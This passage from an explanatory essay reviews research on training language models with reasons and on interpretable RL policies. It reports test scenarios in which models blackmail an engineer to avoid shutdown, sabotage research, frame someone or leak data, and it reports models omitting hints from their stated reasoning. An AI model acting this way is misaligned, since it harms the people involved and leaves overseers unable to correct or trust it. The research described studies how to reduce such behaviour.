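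A program generated the explanations from the correct answer, and the agents needed to see similar explanations many times. The new situations were also new combinations of familiar colours, shapes and textures. An agent deciding whether to deceive its employer faces a much less well-defined situation, since nobody can list the features that might matter.

### Teaching Claude to give ethical reasons

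Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a problem of this second kind. When tested as office agents in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats, with no examples of an agent using tools to pursue a goal.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train Claude not to misbehave. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

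The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples from similar scenarios, in which the assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but did not. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then had Claude write new responses with an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. One instruction told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it now reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on the responses written with the best instruction reduced the rate to about 3%.

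Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasons matter more than the actions. But that instruction also told Claude to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so it may have changed the actions the responses proposed as well as the reasons they gave. The first set of examples also gave reasons. In one, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The experiment therefore compared examples containing some reasoning with examples containing more and better reasoning.

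The researchers also built a set of examples in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
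|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, ordinary responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, best instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice produced the same improvement as training on the enlarged set, with about 1/28 of the text, even though giving advice in a chat is quite unlike acting alone with access to company email. The advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not on held-out measures, so the two methods would have looked equally good on the test scenarios alone.

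The quality of the responses seems to explain much of the result. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response with reference to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of the values and character Claude should have. Without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrevised responses already gave advice on ethical dilemmas, so putting the user in the dilemma can't have been enough. But a rewrite can improve the recommendation, the reasons and the writing at once, and Kutasov and colleagues report no version that improved only one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 also learned from advice it had produced itself, so a hidden channel like the one that carried the preference for owls may have contributed.

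More varied training situations helped even without better reasons. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises for reinforcement learning. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use for them. The model's behaviour in the office scenarios still improved faster than with the plain chats, by a small but significant margin. This fits the view that copying good decisions is enough if the situations are varied enough.

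The company tested its own models on scenarios it chose, and it acknowledges that it can't fully explain several of the effects. The experiments make a good case for training on carefully reasoned responses, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

### Explaining the principles before the examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put the reasons in separate documents, so that two students can train on identical examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution. The method has three stages:

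1. A language model writes many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
2. The student trains on these documents as ordinary text, as it did on web pages when it first learned language.
3. The student trains on examples of the behaviour the spec describes.

In the simplest test, the examples were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about each spec, then gave both copies the same cheese examples. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

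The examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. But a document that explains a taste for cream cheese by a love of affordable things also teaches the model to value affordable things, which might affect its views on transport even without the cheese examples. To check, the researchers tested models that had seen the documents and some general chat training, but not the cheese examples. These models generalised less well than those that had seen both. This is consistent with the documents helping the student interpret the examples, though the documents may also have had some effect on their own.

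The second test resembled Anthropic's. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples that followed the documents were short conversations without tools. Training on the documents and then the examples cut the misbehaviour rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. Documents alone and examples alone were both much less effective than the combination.

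For this test the researchers started from models that already had chat training, rather than models with only their first training on text. In the discussion below *Model spec midtraining*, a forum version of the post, one of them explains that they wanted to see whether the method could improve models already in use.

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also did about as well on one-fortieth of the examples, though that saving doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With the largest sets of examples, up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour without any documents, provided the examples included written reasoning. Pruthi and colleagues' highlights likewise stopped helping once there were enough ordinary examples. The misbehaviour rate can't fall below zero, so a harder test might still have shown a benefit from the documents.

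In the comparison with and without documents, one student had 41 million more tokens of training on subjects such as being replaced. Li and colleagues controlled for this in another experiment with three specs that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They used equal amounts of training text for all three.

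Both additions reduced misbehaviour compared with the rules alone, so part of the benefit came from saying more about the right conduct, with or without reasons. The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Contents of the spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
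| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Of the tests of serious misconduct, this one comes closest to changing only the reasons. It supports the modest claim that explanations make it harder for a model to twist a rule, but it doesn't show that a model with explanations behaves much better overall than one with an equally long list of rules.

### Documents that changed little

In March 2026, two months before these results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result for a similar idea. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. The documents included the AI's reasons for not behaving the other way. All three copies then had the same reasoning training, mostly in mathematics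 and code, with no safety training.

The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The differences shrank or became inconsistent in more realistic conversations, and were not significant on average when the copies acted as agents. The copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour on a test of concern for people's well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. Both did at least as well as the third copy in the conversation tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

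This was a strict control because it kept the subject the same and reversed the conduct and the reasons for it. The content of the documents made little consistent difference except on the questions closest to them. But OpenAI did not then train its copies on examples of good conduct, and Li and colleagues found that documents had far less effect without such examples. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AI systems rather than the principles the model itself should follow. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning was aimed at harmless behaviour and OpenAI's was not.

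*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used a different control. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents of advice and stories based on Claude's constitution. In nearly the same way, it wrote a second set based on a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. The two sets were similar in length and variety. The researchers trained a small addition to an open model's weights on each set, then subtracted one addition from the other to remove what the sets had in common.

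In a test where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the addition based on the constitution almost eliminated leaking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version with the control subtracted did too, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the format of the documents or from extra training itself. A hidden channel is also less likely because the teacher and student were from different model families. But the two sets of documents differed in the conduct they described as well as in the reasons for it. The version with the control subtracted also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, so some of its better behaviour may be general caution.

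A team at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Anthropic and of Li and colleagues to give Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, traits such as not giving way under pressure from a user. Training on chats that showed the traits improved its behaviour in all four tests that differed from the training, including one where the model acts as a therapist and a simulated client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. Training on documents about the traits helped in most of the tests, but took weeks to get right. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked but failed to show them in conversation.

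The team also saw a behavior generalize too broadly. To teach the model when to ask for more information, they wrote examples in which it responded to vague questions by asking for clarification. The model learned to do this all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples showed only cases where asking was right, so "always ask" fitted them as well as the intended rule did. The team suspects that documents work better if they also explain when a trait should give way to something else, but did not test this separately.

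### A method that did not transfer

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which students learned a correct method step by step but still did badly on new problems. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an agent's request. A good explanation lists the facts that forced the decision and no others.

Suppose the rules block any message that contains passwords and goes to a public address. If an intern tries to send one, the right explanation for the block is "passwords, public address". The list "passwords, public address, intern" is sufficient, because these facts guarantee a block, but it isn't minimal, because the message would be blocked whoever sent it. The student never sees the rules, but it has 30 turns in which it can ask whether a list of facts is sufficient or what decision the rules would give for an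 altered request.

A simple algorithm always finds a minimal list:

1. Start with all the facts about the request.
2. Leave out one fact and ask whether the others are sufficient.
3. If they are, drop that fact for good. If not, put it back.
4. Do the same for every other fact, and give the list that remains.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 2,000 worked examples of this algorithm, all from one set of rules called GlassGate, in which each request has ten facts. Every question in the examples had a one-line rationale. The trained student found a minimal list for 92% of new GlassGate requests, whereas the untrained model had never found one.

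The researchers then tested the student on three public sets of rules it had not seen, with three to ten facts per request. Its lists were still sufficient 94% of the time but minimal only 48% of the time. It had apparently learned to ask about ten questions and stop, even when the request had only three facts. In a reverse experiment, a student that learned the same algorithm on public rules got 92% right on those rules and 28% on GlassGate.

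Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model with no training on the task, received a one-sentence instruction to remove any fact it could do without. It got 81% of the GlassGate requests and all 47 public requests right. Most of the public rules involve fewer facts, so they should have been easier for the student too.

Another group of students learned from worked examples written by Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 instead of by the algorithm. When both groups had 148 examples, the students taught by the algorithm did better on GlassGate in all three training runs. The students taught by Claude did better on the public rules, with 50%, 58% and 54% minimal lists compared with 40%, 56% and 44% for the others. But they got nothing right on the only public set with ten facts. They seem to have learned to give short lists, which works when the right answer is short.

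The results suggest that a student can carry out a teacher's method without understanding it. They are weaker evidence about whether teaching the reasons helps. Each rationale accompanied a single step, and the experiment had no version without rationales and none that explained why the algorithm works. A student that knew the aim was to test every fact once would have had a reason to ask three questions about three facts. The comparison with Haiku doesn't isolate the effect of teaching either, because the two models differ in much more than how they learned this task.

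Arunkumar and colleagues also tried giving a student the goal instead of the method. They took a student taught by Claude and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on finding a minimal list and that a program computed without error. After 25 steps, the student's score on held-out GlassGate requests had gone from 53% to 56%, which could easily be chance. A second attempt from another student ended at 6%. A correct reward did not help these students find the method that would earn it, although longer training might have worked better. Ng and Russell's taxi, by contrast, already knows how to plan a route, which is the only reason it can use its reward in a changed town.

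## Are the student's decisions easier to understand?

A student that acts no better than an ordinary copy of its teacher might still be worth having if people could understand its decisions. The argument that concepts or reasons would make this possible has four steps:

1. The student decides through concepts or reasons that people share, such as "a pedestrian is near".
2. A person can therefore read which of them were active when the student braked.
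3. The person can change one of them and see whether the decision changes.
4. Knowing what the decision depends on, the person can predict what the student will do in a new case.

A decision is transparent if every step of this argument holds for it, but any step can fail. A value labelled "pedestrian" may track something other than pedestrians, the rule from the concepts to the action may be too long to follow, and a person who understands one decision may still mispredict the next. Engineers may also be able to make a student readable without transferring any concepts, by copying an ordinary policy into a form short enough to read.

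### A Pong agent that watched its opponent

The best case for the argument comes from Atari games. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. As in Koh and colleagues' design, the decision depends only on concept values, but a SCoBot computes them in stages:

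1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with properties such as their type, size, and current and previous positions.
2. Fixed functions, chosen by people, compute relations such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose an action from these values.
4. VIPER, the algorithm that also built the trees for decision-tree advice, copies the network into a decision tree.

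In the last step, the small network is the teacher and the tree is its student. Both receive the same concepts, which come from the designers, not the teacher.

A person can follow the decision tree's tests to the action it selects. In a skiing game, one agent steered right because its signed horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which makes sense for a skier who has to pass between two flags.

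In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In a recording of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue. The paddle plays the same role here as the painted stripes in the crossing example.

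The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game both dropped to about the level of a random player. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter to a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent playing sensibly.

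To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained without it scored 17.5 out of a possible 21, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

The researchers could have hidden the opponent from an ordinary network too, but the readable tree gave them a reason to try. That supports the claims about reading and changing concepts. The concepts did not stop the agent from learning the wrong cue, because the list included both the ball and the opponent's paddle. Spotting the mistake also required some knowledge of Pong, since a reader who thought following the opponent was good tactics would have found nothing wrong with the tree.

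Reading the tree helps less when the fault is in the reward. In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the baby, and their agents then completed the level. In the skiing game, they first tried an extra reward based on the distance to the two flags, and the resulting agent stopped between them.

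These agents also had an unusual advantage because the object extractor read positions from the game's memory instead of finding them in the image. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the extractor with a detector that learned from images, and the tree with a set of if-then rules. In Pong, the best such agent scored 14.4, close to the 15.0 it reached with perfect object positions. In Boxing, the score fell from 91.2 to 51.8. In the skiing game, the detector labelled many of the trees on the slope as the skier, so a person who read that "the skier" was 15 pixels from a flag might be reading about a tree.

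### How VIPER copies a policy into a tree

The rival approach copies the policy of any trained network into a readable form. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER to do this, though mainly to produce policies that software could check for errors. VIPER follows the same rounds as DAgger, with a decision tree as the student, but it trains each tree on a sample of the recorded cases rather than on all of them. The probability of drawing a case is proportional to its weight, the future reward the agent would lose by taking the worst available action.

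If the teacher supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of rewards. At the crossing, where the teacher gives 0.70 to braking and 0.05 to accelerating, the weight is ln 0.70 − ln 0.05, or about 2.64. In a state where the teacher gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to the three actions, the weight is about 0.03, so VIPER would draw the crossing nearly ninety times as often.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why this matters. A turning near the left end leads to a prize, and a slightly smaller prize sits at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the turning. Suppose the student must either always go left or always go right. If it always goes left, it disagrees with the teacher only at the turning, but it earns nothing. If it always goes right, it disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full prize. DAgger counts disagreements, so it would choose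 the student that goes left. VIPER would choose the one that goes right, because a wrong step in most of the corridor loses no reward if the agent then turns round, while missing the turning loses all of it.

The weights also make the trees much smaller. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score in Pong.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
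| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (the maximum) | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree of 769 nodes is hard to read as a whole, but each decision follows one path with at most 16 tests. A tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than its teacher. These trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

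Software can check a tree in more cases than any person could. Bastani and colleagues made a simple version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in fifty test games. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, ran the program again, and proved that the new tree never loses. This is the strongest form of the fourth step of the transparency argument, because the proof covers every starting position the researchers allowed.

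### Does the tree explain the teacher?

In that simple game, the neural network that taught the tree did not make the same mistake, so the researchers learned nothing about the network by finding the tree's error.

This doesn't matter if the tree is the agent that acts. If the network acts and the tree only explains it, the tree has to choose the same actions as the network, and VIPER's weights can make them agree less often. The student that always goes right in the corridor earns a good reward but mispredicts the teacher's action at almost every step.

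Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to VIPER and similar methods. On one combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II, they report that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time. Their own method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever teacher and student differ:

```
adjusted reward = future reward
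                  − η × ( teacher's probability of the action
                          − student's probability of the action )²
```

A larger η makes agreement more important. They report that this improved both agreement and performance on three StarCraft II tasks.

Even if the tree always chose the same action as the teacher, it might do so for different reasons. When Bastani and colleagues copied a Pong network, the network received the whole screen, but the tree received only the movements of the ball and its own paddle, so it could not refer to the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues later found that similar networks fail when they can't see the opponent. If Bastani and colleagues' network also relied on the opponent, their tree used the ball instead, and a reader of the tree would find a sensible but false explanation of the teacher's decisions. The tree might still play better than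 the network, since it should be able to manage without seeing the opponent.

The people who build the tree choose the terms it uses to describe a situation, so the student can be readable without receiving any of the teacher's concepts. The same is true of SCoBots. Their success supports using shared concepts, but it doesn't show that they have to come from a teacher.

### Measuring readability without readers

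It is slow and expensive to ask people how readable each policy is. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues looked for a way to measure readability by computer in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They copied trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums of several inputs, and small neural networks. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote policies as plain Python programs that spell out every operation.

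They then measured how long a program takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand. They also measured its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

One of their examples controls a car in a valley, which has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The program uses the car's position p and velocity v to calculate a score for each action, and takes the action with the highest score:

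```
push left  =  0.969 p − 30.830 v + 0.575
no push    = −0.205 p + 22.592 v − 0.630
push right = −0.763 p +  8.237 v + 0.054
```

If the car is at position −0.5 and moving right at 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. The program roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A person can work this out from three lines and use it to predict new cases.

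Sometimes a tree was easier to read by one measurement and a neural network by the other. Trees chose an action faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree. But a neural network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No kind of policy offered the best balance between readability and performance on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. More readable policies did not always score lower, and in Pong only the simpler policies solved the game. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers describing each situation, compared with 20 in Pong. On Atari games and simulated robots, the students on average did worse than their teachers. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree is a poor fit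 for the teacher's policy.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measurements support conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, such as that trees are easier to understand than equations. But they measure only the effort of reading. "If there are stripes, brake" is about as short and quick as "if there is a pedestrian, brake". The program for the car would also get the same measurements if p and v were unnamed values from inside a network, although nobody could then say what it was doing.

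### Concept values that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck gives each value a name, but the value can contain more information than the name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to give the probabilities of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to decide from only these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". From that information alone, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

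The extra information was in the exact probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 1 does, so the first network might give the 9 a probability of 0.01 of being a 4, instead of 0.0001. Hinton and colleagues used small differences like this to teach a student about a digit it had never seen. In a bottleneck, the same differences influence the decision, but a person who reads only "is a 4: no" can't see them.

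This problem is known as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as follows:

```
I( network's concept value ; answer )  >  I( true concept ; answer )
```

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. In the digit experiment, the true concepts contain no information about the answer. For the network to reach 69% accuracy on equal numbers of odd and even digits, its two values together must contain at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

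Leakage gets worse if the list leaves out a concept that matters. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had values for only two of the conditions. When exactly one of those two holds, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. A model using only those two conditions should therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with a probability of at most 0.875, counting ties as half. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two values must have carried information about the third condition too.

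In the crossing example, leakage could mislead a person who both reads the concept and changes it. Suppose the student's only concept is "a pedestrian is near", and it brakes only if the concept's value is above 0.95. The value is 0.99 for a pedestrian on painted stripes and 0.91 for a pedestrian elsewhere. A person would read "a pedestrian is near" in both cases and not know why the student braked in only one. Switching the value from 0.01 to 0.99 would make the student brake, which would seem to confirm that it brakes for pedestrians.

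Mahinpei and colleagues tested three remedies for leakage: training the concept network before the decision network, adding spare values for missing concepts, and removing correlations between the concept values. Leakage remained in every case. The digit experiment already used the first remedy.

Rounding each value to yes or no works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer, and rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no values can together reveal a lot about simple data, so rounding helps less when there are many values. They also see a use for the unrounded values. If these predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the designers may have chosen the wrong concepts or left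 some out.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists leakage and unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of models that learn labelled concepts. The original SCoBots avoid this kind of leakage because fixed functions compute their values, so a value labelled "distance" is just a distance. In Pong, the value for the opponent's position was accurate, but the agent made an error by relying on it.

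Some concepts have no accurate name. Pravetz could change an agent's move by changing its concept, but each concept was a numbered cluster of board positions. The ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were also hard to put into words. Circuit distillation identifies parts of a network that engineers can switch off, but someone has to find out what each part does. In all of these cases, a person can change something and see the effect without being able to say what they changed.

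### When the stated reason is not the cause

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary English, but the reason it gives may not be what caused the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

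A student that learns from written reasoning like this may also learn the omissions. Its loss is lower when its text is closer to the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's text mentions the real cause. If the teacher usually leaves out the hint, training pushes the student to leave it out too.

A student's explanations can be unfaithful even when its teacher's are faithful. The student can copy the sentence "a pedestrian is near" and still brake because of the crosswalk stripes. Finding out why the student brakes therefore requires testing the student rather than the teacher.

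One test is to stop the student after it writes its reason, change the sentence from "a pedestrian is near" to "the road is clear", and let it choose an action. If it still brakes, the sentence probably had little effect on the decision. If it drives on, the sentence did affect the decision, but the student may have written the original sentence because it saw crosswalk stripes. To check this, the researcher also has to remove the pedestrian from the scene, leave the stripes, and see whether the student still writes that a pedestrian is near.

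### Can people predict what the agent will do?

If an explanation helps people understand an agent, they should be able to use it to predict the agent's next action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested this with 29 people. The agents were a medic and an engineer in a simulated search and rescue. Some engineers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. An engineer walking east could be doing either, so people needed to know its strategy to predict its next action.

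The researchers copied the agent's policy into a decision tree and took the path of tests that led to the current action. A language model then turned this path into an explanation in plain English. The participants predicted the agent's next action without an explanation, read one, and predicted again. For comparison, some of the explanations came from other sources:

| Source of the other explanation | Odds of a correct prediction with the new method, relative to it |
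|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 times as high |
| Language model that saw examples of the agent's behaviour | 14.2 times as high |
| The tree path, put into words with a fixed template | 18.1 times as high |
| Human expert | No significant difference |

Four times the odds means that someone who would predict the agent correctly half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one. This is the best evidence here that a readable copy can help people predict an agent.

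The template contained the same decision-tree path that the language model had used, yet the odds ratios suggest that people predicted worse with it than with no explanation. A person may be able to read each test in a decision tree and still have no idea what the agent is trying to do.

The language model that makes the path easier to understand can also add false statements. The participants marked anything they thought was false or illogical, but what they marked was not significantly related to what was actually false. On average, they also had no clear preference between explanations based on the tree and explanations based on examples of behaviour, although the tree-based ones led to much better predictions. Some said they liked an explanation even though they knew it didn't fit the agent, because it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy.

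This makes it harder to interpret studies that only ask people for ratings. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024) had a network sort moments from video games into clusters while it learned to play. Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable the clusters were. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 for most statements and games. The ratings suggest that participants could see something in common between the clips, but they did not have to predict what the agent would do.

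An explanation of an agent's current action may not be enough to predict its next one. In the search-and-rescue study, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the next action of agents that were about to finish a short task, such as clearing a pile of rubble. For agents that prioritized rescue, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with an explanation based on the tree path and 65% with one written without information about the agent's policy, though each percentage comes from only 20 cases. The path covered only the tests relevant to the action the agent was completing, so it rarely indicated what the agent would do afterwards.

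The agents in these tests followed simple strategies that the researchers wrote by hand, so a tree may describe them better than it would describe a large network that learned its own strategy. The researchers acknowledge that such an explanation might not reflect how the agent actually makes its decisions. They argue that it can still be useful if it captures the agent's general behaviour, just as people use rough ideas about one another's motives.

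Neither study tested whether receiving a teacher's concepts makes a student easier to predict. Researchers could train one student on the teacher's actions alone and another on both the actions and the concepts, then give people equal time to study each student before predicting its actions. For the second student, people would also see the concept values. The test would have to include scenes in which pedestrians and crosswalk stripes appear separately, because at an ordinary crossing, a person who thought the student braked for pedestrians would predict its action correctly even if it braked for the stripes.
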